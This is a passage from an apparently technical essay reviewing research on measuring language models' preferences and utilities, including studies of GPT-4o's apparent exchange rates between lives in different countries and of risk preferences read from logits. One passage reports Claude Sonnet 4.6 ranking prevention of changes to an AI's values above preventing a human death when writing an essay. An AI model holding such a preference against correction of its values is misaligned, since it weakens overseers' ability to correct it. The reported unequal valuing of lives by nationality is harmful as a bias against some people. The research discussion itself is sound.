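where v is the stated payment. IPO's loss is the same, apart from a constant factor, if v is always 1/2. Both methods aim for a finite gap, but here the gap comes from a measurement.

In one experiment, people chose between two simple models that gave different answers to only three prompts. Training on payments favoured the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods gave different results, training on payments favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO did so 33% of the time.

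A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the real payment data produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained with DPO (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each comparison by the stated payment raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The DPO model did better on differences of style, which suggests that training on payments traded minor improvements for more important ones.

Graded labels are a less precise alternative to payments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded labels were better calibrated and made far fewer errors with large reward gaps. Whitfill and Slocum object that a rating of 5 need not mean five times as much as a rating of 1. Money has a meaningful scale, but nobody in their study had to pay. They also divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which makes the amounts easier to combine but removes any evidence that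 one person cared more about the answers than another.

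## GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly finished language models prefer one outcome to another. In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 life in Japan. They inferred this exchange rate from the model's choices in a long series of two-option questions, without asking it for one directly.

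Their main experiments used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model two outcomes, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually sampled ten answers in each order at a temperature of 1, for 20 answers per pair. They tested 23 models.

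They then fitted a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a noise level σ_x:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, chose more decisively. They also had fewer cycles in their preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities predicted new choices more accurately for larger models.

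These results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but much weaker evidence of how much they prefer one outcome to another. Mazeika and colleagues scored the fitted utilities only on whether they predicted the preferred outcome in each pair, so utilities with badly wrong gaps between outcomes could still score 100%.

The measure of decisiveness averages over both orders of the options, so a small model that always answers "A" looks undecided, even though its answer to each prompt never varies. Larger models may therefore look more decisive partly because the order affects them less.

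### Where the gaps come from

When a model picks the same outcome in all 20 answers, the gap between the two outcomes could be anything above about 1.8 logits, as with the tea drinker. We can only get an upper limit from chains of closer pairs on which the model's answers vary.

A set of 500 outcomes contains many close pairs. Suppose the average utilities are spread evenly from −3 to 3, roughly the range Mazeika and colleagues report, and every σ is 1. An outcome in the middle of that range then has about 83 others within 0.5 of it, and the model would choose the higher-utility outcome in these pairs at most 64% of the time. If every σ were 0.1, the model's choices would be much more consistent, but the same outcome would still have about 17 others within 0.1 of it, and the model would choose the higher-utility outcome in those pairs at most 76% of the time.

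The researchers' program looks for such pairs. After an initial round of random comparisons, it fits the utilities and selects new pairs whose fitted averages are close together and whose outcomes have rarely been compared. Mazeika and colleagues found that this gave more accurate predictions than random selection for the same number of questions.

In an optional last step, the program takes pairs it has not shown the language model, fills in a winner wherever the fitted utilities predict one with high confidence, and fits the utilities again. These results look like evidence but don't come from the language model, and because they are all one-sided, they can widen the gaps between utilities further.

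### Answers that depend on the order

Many of the close pairs look close only because the model's answer depends on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and various sums of money:

| Sum | Answer with money as A | Answer with car as A | Recorded share for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B (car) | A (car) | 0% |
| $3,000 | A (money) | A (car) | 50% |
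| $10,000 | A (money) | B (money) | 100% |

At $3,000, the model always answers "A", so ten samples of each prompt would give ten choices of the money and ten of the car. Averaging these gives a 50–50 split, the same as coin flips would give on average, even though the model's behaviour is completely predictable.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret these answers as how the model expresses indifference when forced to choose. In the pairs they examined, GPT-4o tended to default to "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "B". Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices for a wide range of models, which supports their interpretation. But a constant bias towards "A" would produce the same answers whenever it outweighed a weak preference, and averaging would then make that preference look like indifference. The model's logits can show how strong the bias is.

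The fitting procedure then turns these records into gaps. Suppose a model always answers "A" when it compares tea with coffee or coffee with water, but always picks tea over water. With 20 answers per pair, the records are 10–10, 10–10 and 20–0. If every σ is 1, the best fit puts tea about 1.4 above water, with coffee halfway between. A million answers per pair in the same proportions would give the same result. The fit is also poor, because it predicts that the model will choose tea over water only 83% of the time.

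Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own σ. Such a fit can explain the same records by giving coffee a very large σ, so that every comparison with coffee looks like a coin flip. The gap between tea and water can then grow without limit relative to their own noise. In practice, its size would depend on when the optimiser stops or on any limits placed on σ. The language model never varied its answer to any prompt, so whether the gap is 1.4 or much larger depends entirely on the assumptions about noise.

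### Temperature and the number of samples

Mazeika and colleagues also refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at different temperatures. The fitted averages barely changed, with correlations above 0.99.

One likely reason is that lowering the temperature changes the answers much only when the model has a moderate preference. If the two options' logits differ by 1, for example, the model picks the option with the higher logit 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Very one-sided answers can hardly become more consistent, and if the logits are equal, the model splits its answers evenly at any temperature above zero.

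Correlation also doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it would be exactly 1 even if halving the temperature doubled every fitted gap. The result therefore shows that the outcomes kept their relative positions, but the gaps between them may have changed size.

The number of samples had a larger effect on GPT-4o's utilities. Suppose a model picks its favourite of two options 95% of the time, whichever is listed first. If it is asked once in each order, its answers will be unanimous 90% of the time. If it is asked ten times in each order, they will be unanimous only 36% of the time, because a larger sample is more likely to include an exception.

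### From utilities to exchange rates

We can find an exchange rate from ordinal information alone, without knowing the sizes of utility gaps. If a model prefers 1 Japanese life to 9 American lives, but prefers 11 American lives to 1 Japanese life, its choice switches somewhere between 9 and 11, so the rate lies in that range.

Near-deterministic choices are well suited to measuring an exchange rate. If the rate is between 1 and 1,000, seven questions that each halve the range on a logarithmic scale would leave a range about 6% wide. The car example works the same way and puts the car's value between $1,000 and $10,000. Asking about more sums would narrow this range until the model started answering "A" in both orders.

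Mazeika and colleagues instead calculated the rates from the fitted utilities. For N units of a good X, such as lives in one country, they fitted the curve

U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X,

and looked for quantities of two goods with equal utility. If the curves for American and Japanese lives have the same slope a, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a).

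The numerator is the utility gap between one life in each country. If this gap is 0.5, the exchange rate is 2.7 at a slope of 0.5, 12 at a slope of 0.2, and 148 at a slope of 0.1. When a model's fitted utility rises slowly with the number of lives, even a small gap between countries produces a large exchange rate.

Small errors grow in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues dropped goods whose curves had a mean squared error above 0.05, so the remaining curves could still have a typical error of up to about 0.22. At a slope of 0.2, shifting one country's whole curve by that much would change the rate by a factor of three. Errors at different quantities should partly cancel, so the real uncertainty may be smaller.

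If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. Suppose the utility of N cups of coffee is ln(N) and the utility of N cups of tea is 0.5 × ln(N) + 1. One cup of tea is then worth 2.7 cups of coffee, but 100 cups of tea are worth only 27 cups of coffee.

The cardinal scale therefore affects the exchange rates through the logarithmic curve. Cubing every utility would leave all the switching points unchanged, but the new utilities would no longer follow a logarithmic curve, and fitting one to them would generally give different rates. The original curves often fitted very well, so they may be a reasonable way to estimate switching points between tested quantities. Estimates outside the tested range depend much more on the curve's shape.

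Asking for amounts directly does not guarantee a consistent scale either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for judgements in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between them if the first cost $50 more. The paper reports large, persistent discrepancies, especially between these two kinds of question, so no single utility function could reproduce the answers.

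Critics have also questioned whether the rates measure how much GPT-4o values lives. The model chooses which state of the world it would prefer, and news that people in a country were saved from death may be evidence about conditions there. A model could therefore prefer one piece of news to another without valuing the people differently.

### Adding a neutral option

A forced choice makes a model pick a side even if it would pick neither when given the option. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much this matters by asking GPT-4o about every pair of 11 countries from the exchange-rate study. They asked about each pair in both directions and repeated the trials three times, all at temperature 1. One version used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and the other used a four-point scale without a midpoint.

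With the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50. The four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, as the original study had.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the original finding depends heavily on the format of the question. Their result is hard to reconcile with a strong, openly expressed preference for some nationalities. It fits a model that is almost indifferent between them but breaks ties consistently, in which case the hierarchy could be real but trivial.

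It also fits a model that has learned to give the neutral answer whenever it compares groups of people. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

Offering unequal numbers of lives would help separate these explanations, since Khan and colleagues varied only the countries. A model that values all lives equally should save ten Americans over one Japanese person, even with a neutral option available. A model that answers "no preference" to this choice too is probably avoiding the question. Choosing the Japanese person would be evidence for the original exchange rate.

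### Changing the task around the question

Mazeika and colleagues had already tested whether the wording of their questions mattered. They translated the prompts into seven languages, changed the punctuation and spelling, rephrased the question, relabelled the options and placed the question after long software-engineering logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities were strongly correlated across these variations.

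None of these changes gave the model a different reason to choose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared the results with a plain version of the question. They tested five models on all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes, with ten answers per pair in each order. Each model made 122,500 choices across the four writing tasks and the plain question, and could reason for up to 768 tokens before each answer.

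The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, compared with none in the plain version.

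This shows why a strong correlation does little to support exchange rates. When the outcomes range from nuclear war to owing a dollar, the correlation mostly reflects differences that no context is likely to overturn. If the slope of a utility curve is 0.2, a utility shift of only 0.46 changes an exchange rate tenfold, but it would hardly affect a correlation across outcomes with utilities from −3 to 3.

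Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 between contexts for the median pair of outcomes. This number is harder to interpret than the changes in rank because they define the exchange rate as the ratio of two fitted utilities, with "no change" set at zero. It therefore depends on the sizes of the utility gaps, not just on a switching point. The factor of 2.47 also compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, which would differ somewhat through sampling error alone. The average change between two contexts was a smaller factor of 1.55 for the median pair.

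Anthropic found similar effects in a pairwise preference test, which it reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Trhlik and colleagues, the preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, although the test covered only one family of models and a narrow set of questions about model welfare.

### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

Searching for a switching point works only if improving an option never makes a model less likely to choose it. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this assumption with 100 "ladders". Each ladder contained one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, three worse versions of it and three better ones. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked that the seven versions were in a sensible order.

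The researchers compared each version with 30 fixed statements. They asked every question 20 times at a temperature of 0, putting each option first half the time. This gave 3,000 curves for each of 16 model configurations. Each curve showed how often the model chose each of the seven versions over one fixed statement, and it passed if it never fell as the outcome improved.

On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. The models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly, so they usually recognised which one was better. Larger models were not always more consistent, but letting them reason first usually helped:

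| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The test can be too harsh, because one small dip makes a whole curve fail even if the model's choices otherwise follow the ladder closely. Order effects can cause a dip. If the model picks one version in both orders but answers "A" in both orders for the next version up, the curve falls from 1 to 0.5.

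It can also be too lenient, because flat curves pass. If all seven versions are much better than the statement, a sharp model chooses each version over the statement, whether or not it can tell the versions apart. Ajayi and colleagues note that the curves for Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, were notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any configuration.

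Neither problem is a reason to trust a precise exchange rate. If the model can choose a worse version of an outcome over a statement, but choose that same statement over a better version, its choice may switch back and forth as the outcome improves, and an observer who stops at the first switch could get the rate badly wrong.

### Sharper choices with scale and training

Newer models also make consistent choices between pairs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure on seven models from families including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen. Utilities fitted to the models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of new choices. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium) applied a similar method to newer models and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives roughly equally across race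 and sex.

Other researchers have varied how they collect the data. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers to each. No program has to select the pairs, but many of the questions are about pairs where one option is strongly preferred.

Capability and sharpness are also linked in choices about tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models that had to perform whichever task they chose. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

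Comparing finished models cannot show whether size or training makes their choices nearly deterministic. Mazeika and colleagues mainly used chat models, which developers had already trained to follow instructions. Training is a plausible cause, because the KL-penalised training described earlier can make choices nearly deterministic at a low λ. Testing this requires comparing versions of the same model.

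In a comparison by Ajayi and colleagues, 10.1% of curves passed for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been pre-trained, while 79.5% passed for the post-trained version without reasoning. Yet the base version showed a significant trend more often, in 87.4% of curves compared with 79.1%.

Sharpening could explain both differences. Suppose a base model chooses the seven versions with probabilities 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.90. The curve fails because it dips from 0.45 to 0.43. If training makes the model always give its more likely answer, the probabilities become 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The curve now passes even though the underlying ranking still contains the same mistake, and most of the evidence of a gradual trend is gone.

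But the researchers also measured the two versions differently, reading the base model's probabilities directly and counting the post-trained model's answers at a temperature of 0. Counting at that temperature would remove small dips even if training had changed nothing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from training.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a better-matched method for comparing checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The method uses next-token probabilities throughout, collects 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, and sets every σ to 1. It then resamples the same items for each model to estimate the uncertainty in the differences in decisiveness.

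### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

If a preference matters to a model, we might expect it to influence what the model does outside a questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the rankings extend beyond replies of "A" or "B", but the model doesn't have to give anything up to name a painting.

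Zhou and Ackerman asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the outcomes.

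They ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for more effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for high-utility outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is small. The models could do better work, because their work improved when they were asked for more effort, and the judges could tell the difference.

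This is useful evidence about the size of the gaps. If GPT-4o's successors cared ten times as much about some lives as others, the difference might affect their work at least slightly. If they are almost indifferent and break ties consistently, we would expect sharp choices in the questionnaire and no effect on their essays, which is what Zhou and Ackerman found. It is also possible that the fitted rankings have no connection to how hard a model works, however large the gaps are. The harmful outcomes did reduce quality, but developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the drop may not reflect the same kind of utility.

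*Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Persistence may be more sensitive to preferences than essay quality is, or the models may have had stronger preferences between these recipients. The essay result therefore does not show that models' preferences never influence what they do.

When the options are tasks that a model has to perform, it can also be offered a real alternative to both. *Social Priors* (2026) has models choose between creative and tedious tasks and lets them opt out. Setting the utility of opting out to zero separates tasks a model would rather do from those it would rather avoid, which a forced choice cannot do. The paper measures choices using first-token probabilities, with the options presented in both orders, so it can measure strong preferences without sampling until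 a model picks the option it usually rejects.

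## Reading risk preferences from a model's logits

When a language model chooses between two options, it computes a logit for each, even if it almost never picks one of them. Buchanan and Foster used these logits to measure how language models trade return against risk, and then tested whether the logits behave like preferences.

### Sampling as random utility

Their proof that sampling a single token is exactly a random utility model covers a model's whole vocabulary. Let u_i be the logit of token i and T the sampling temperature. Add T × ε_i to each logit, where the ε_i are independent Gumbel draws, and pick the token with the highest total. The probability of picking token i then follows in three steps:

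1. Hold ε_i fixed and write t = exp(−ε_i). Token i beats token j with probability exp(−t × exp((u_j − u_i)/T)).
2. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that token i beats every other token, exp(−t × (K − 1)). Here K is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/T) over all tokens, and token i itself contributes the 1.
3. For Gumbel noise, t has density exp(−t). Averaging over t gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.

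Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u_i/T) gives exp(u_i/T) / Σ_j exp(u_j/T), the formula that the software uses to sample.

The proof works for any logits, so it shows only that they are utilities of the tokens "A" and "B". Experiments are needed to determine whether they are also utilities of what A and B stand for.

If a model's logits are a valid measure of its risk preferences, reading them is much more efficient than sampling answers. A model with a gap of 7.4 logits gives the answer with the lower logit about once in 1,650 draws at T = 1. An observer would need about 6,600 draws to estimate that gap with a standard error of 0.5, whereas reading the logits gives it exactly from one run of the model.

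### The portfolio task

Buchanan and Foster's prompt offers two annual investment portfolios and tells the model to reply with A or B only. In their example, option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has 12% and 20%. They assume that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − ρ × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The number ρ measures risk aversion. At ρ = 0 only the expected return matters, and a larger ρ means a larger penalty for risk. The model's logit for A minus its logit for B is then

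κ × (V_A − V_B) + a position effect,

where κ is the number of logits per unit of utility.

The researchers recorded the logit gaps for 680 pairs of portfolios, in both orders, on seven open-weight models, whose logits anyone can read. Swapping the portfolios reverses the utility difference but not the position effect, so half the difference between the two gaps leaves only the utility difference. Regressing these corrected gaps on return and risk gives κ and ρ. Because ρ is a ratio of two slopes, doubling every logit would not change it.

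For five closed models, they relied mainly on samples. They drew 20 answers at T = 1 to each of 400 pairs in each order, and estimated κ and ρ by maximum likelihood.

| Model | Estimated from | κ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Samples | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3 14B | Logits | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | Samples | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Samples | 0.393 | 0.004 |
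| GPT-4o | Samples | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3 8B | Logits | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Samples | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.039 | 0.009 |

All twelve models were risk averse. A portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% illustrates the range of ρ. If the standard deviation rose to 35%, the return would have to rise to about 11.1% to offset the extra risk for Qwen3 8B, and to about 15.2% for Ministral.

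The values of κ differ far more, by a factor of 38. If one portfolio is five units of utility better than another, Gemma 4 picks the worse one about 0.06% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B picks it 45% of the time. Gemma 4's choices may just be less noisy, so this difference doesn't show that it puts more weight on money.

### Bounding ρ with sampled answers

An observer who sees only near-deterministic answers can still learn about ρ. If one portfolio has both a higher return and more risk than another, the formula for V implies that a model prefers it exactly when

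ρ < (difference in μ) / (difference in σ² + μ²).

In the example prompt the right-hand side is 7/419, or 0.017, so a model that always picks B has a ρ below 0.017. All twelve models meet this bound, so it doesn't distinguish them. A better test compares the portfolio that has a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation with a riskier one that has a 35% standard deviation. A model that refuses the riskier portfolio at a return of 11% but takes it at 12% has a ρ between 0.0029 and 0.0054. This is the same reasoning that bounded the doctor's costs, and it works for any κ.

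Even Gemma 4 gives mixed answers close to the switch. Its estimated utility for the riskier 12% portfolio is only 0.35 higher than for the original one, so it should choose the 12% portfolio 63% of the time. An observer who knows T can identify κ from sampled choices by measuring how quickly the answers shift as the return rises. At T = 0 the answers switch all at once, so the choices only put bounds on ρ.

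The best pairs to ask about therefore depend on whether the observer sees logits or only samples. Pairs that differ widely in return and risk give the most precise slopes from logits, but Buchanan and Foster note that with samples the answers to such pairs are too predictable to reveal much. They suggest a second round of questions near the estimated switch point, but used the same questions for every model so that the results would be comparable.

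### Position effects

Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios. If a model's logits depended only on the value of the portfolios, A and B would have equal logits. To measure departures from equality, they used the index 2/(1 + exp(gap)), where the gap is the absolute difference between the two logits. The index is 1 when the logits are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

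Qwen3 14B scored 0.001, which corresponds to a gap of about 7.6 logits. At that model's κ, a difference of 12 units of utility, or roughly 12 percentage points of return, would produce the same gap. Anyone who saw only its logits for this prompt would conclude that it strongly preferred one of two identical portfolios to the other. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

The effect of position was much smaller when the portfolios differed. On the 680 pairs used for estimation, it averaged 1.4 logits for Qwen3 14B. For Qwen3 8B, it favoured A by 0.3 logits on those pairs but B by 1.0 on randomly chosen pairs. No single correction for a model would therefore work on every question. Asking each question in both orders still corrects for the effect, as long as it is the same both times for that pair.

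Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position sometimes decided the open-weight models' answers even when the portfolios differed, although their main text says this happens only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequences. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, the models always chose it in both orders. But when a higher return came with more risk, they picked the same position in both orders for 14% of pairs. For pairs designed to have equal utility, the figure was 42%.

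### A third option that nobody should choose

In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both A and B in return and in risk. Within any one prompt, the odds of choosing A over B depend only on the logits for A and B. But adding an option changes the prompt, so the model may give A and B different logits.

It usually did. They scored the change in the log odds of A over B with the same index as before. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which makes Llama look far more consistent. But the index measures changes in logits, so a model with a small κ scores well almost automatically. Dividing by κ gives a rough estimate of the typical change in units of utility:

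| Model | Index | Change in logits | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

By this measure, Gemma 4 was the most stable of the seven models and Llama 3.1 8B was one of the least stable. In both, an irrelevant option changed the apparent utility gap about as much as a two to six percentage point change in return would.

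Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. The evidence about intensity is strong, and another of their results supports it. When they replaced the 680 pairs with random ones, the estimated κ rose by 7% to 47% for all seven open-weight models, while ρ changed by at most 12%. They had chosen the original pairs partly for their large differences in return and risk, so one explanation is that logit gaps grow less than proportionally as utility gaps widen. In that case, a gap of 10 logits represents more than twice as large a difference in utility as a gap of 5.

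The evidence about order is more mixed. Every model gave a higher probability to a portfolio that was better in both respects, and cycles were rare, though Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most. But choosing such a portfolio is easy. On harder questions the order depends on ρ, and for some models ρ changed with the wording. Presenting the same portfolios in a compact table lowered ρ from 0.011 to 0.004 for Ministral and from 0.009 to 0.0002 for Llama 3.1 8B, which made Llama almost indifferent to risk. Gemma 4 stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 in all three wordings tested.

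### Hotel rooms and a price rule

A different problem arises when a model's choices fit a simple rule too well. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between Hong Kong hotel rooms for a user in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* The rooms differed in view, floor, club access, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. Each model answered 240 questions at temperature 0, and the researchers fitted a logit model to the answers. The willingness to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the size of the price coefficient, so β cancels out.

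With no information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro was willing to pay about HK$850 for club access, compared with HK$437 in an earlier study of hotel guests. When the researchers described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, price predicted every one of Gemini's choices, so no finite price coefficient fitted best, just as no finite utility gap did for the tea drinker.

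Gemini's choices don't establish that it disregarded comfort entirely for this user, although Reusens and colleagues suggest it did. Room prices differed in steps of HK$400, so a model that valued a harbour view at HK$100 would also pick the cheaper room whenever prices differed. Asking about rooms HK$50 or HK$150 apart could show where the model switches to the cheaper room, and rooms at the same price would show whether the view mattered at all.

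GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B chose the cheapest room for the student in more than 95% of questions. The researchers could fit the model to these answers, but the estimates depended on at most about a dozen exceptions. Some estimates made little sense, such as a willingness to pay HK$190 to avoid club access.

The opposite description, of a user on a business trip with all expenses paid, also caused problems. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. Price barely affected the choices, so the researchers were dividing by a price coefficient close to zero.

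Wording had a large effect even when the prompt didn't describe a user. Leaving out a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. Describing the harbour view more enthusiastically doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two.

### Estimating noise together with preferences

The hotel study used a model with noise, even though sampling at a temperature of 0 adds none. Reusens and colleagues explain that this noise represents differences between questions that the listed features don't capture. Other researchers have tried to estimate such noise separately.

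In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) estimates β together with an agent's beliefs and utilities. Setting the best outcome's utility to 1 and the worst outcome's to 0 fixes the scale, so β measures how closely choices follow expected utility over that range. If an agent picks the best option every time, only the prior keeps the estimate of β finite.

In Helzner's simulations, a moderate number of choices revealed little about the utilities. Replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with gambles that had stated odds narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%, even though such gambles identify the utilities in theory. The number of choices mattered more for β, where doubling the ordinary choices from 25 to 50 reduced the typical error by 27%.

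Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which chose between insurance claims to investigate and between gambles on urns. Each model made 300 choices at each of five temperatures. For GPT-4o's choices between urn gambles, the estimated β was 110 at T = 0, 107 at T = 0.3 and 52 at T = 1.5. If sampling were the only source of noise, β would be infinite at T = 0 and fall by a factor of five between T = 0.3 and T = 1.5. Most of the estimated noise must therefore have other sources, such as features of the gambles that the fitted utilities leave out.

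Claude's estimates showed no clear trend with temperature. This is weak evidence that temperature didn't matter, because the insurance experiment could reliably detect only an effect larger than the one Helzner found for GPT-4o.

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) separate several kinds of imperfect choice. Three open-weight models played with a scripted partner in games where they could contribute to a shared good, avert a shared loss or use up a common resource. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own money, its partner's money, inequality and the environment. The sizes of the weights on money, inequality and the environment had to add up to 1, which fixed the scale of utility.

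Along with the weights, they estimated β, a tendency to repeat the last action, limits on planning, and a lapse rate ε. In a lapse, the model picks an action at random whatever its value. For a choice between two options, this makes the probability of the worse one

ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Lapses make slips much less informative. If the lapse rate ε is 2%, the agent picks the worse option 1.03% of the time when the logit gap βΔ is 8 and 1.00% of the time when it is 12. When the gap is 8, each choice gives even an observer who knows ε only about 1/32 as much information about the gap as it would if the agent never lapsed. An observer who ignored lapses would estimate both gaps at about 4.6 logits.

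To help separate noise from preferences, Abels and colleagues repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times. The full model predicted new choices better than one that assumed perfect planning and near-deterministic choice. Part of this advantage was inevitable, because a near-deterministic model gives slips a tiny probability and is penalized heavily for each one. But the full model also predicted the chosen action correctly more often, which that penalty can't explain. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that a better fit doesn't prove theirs is the only way to separate preferences from noise.

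The estimated preferences also differed between the games and a set of standard one-off questions. For models with no assigned character, the estimated weight on a partner's money was about equal to the weight on the model's own money in the questions, but almost zero in the games.

### Answers after reasoning

Buchanan and Foster's proof applies to a single token, but many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the final token's logits then depend on that reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning ends in favour of A 70% of the time, and the model then states its conclusion with 99.99% probability. The final logits always differ by 9.2, but the log odds of the model answering A are only 0.8. A researcher has to sample the model's reasoning many times to estimate those log odds, which is again hard if the model almost always reaches the same conclusion.

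Buchanan and Foster tried reasoning prompts on four small models. The estimated κ rose for all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 8B, so choices became sharper. ρ rose for two models and fell for the other two. Position effects grew for all four, even relative to κ. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect grew from 0.2 to 2.6 logits, or from about 4 to 14 units of utility.

Reasoning can still make choices more orderly in other ways, as it usually did in the ladder test by Ajayi and colleagues. But even a sharper or more orderly answer may depend heavily on which option came first.

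### Scores for answers that almost never appear

Logits would be a poor guide to strong preferences if training left the scores of unlikely answers more or less arbitrary, and ordinary training does little to constrain those scores. Suppose an answer should have a probability of 1 in 1,650 but a model gives it 1 in 10,000, which makes the gap between the logits 1.8 too large. This error adds only about 0.0006 to the model's average loss on that question, compared with a total loss of 0.69 on a coin flip.

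Training with a KL penalty has the same weakness. The DPO identity recovers reward gaps exactly from the optimal policy, but the same mistake lowers the training objective by only about 0.0003 × λ, so a developer could stop training long before correcting it.

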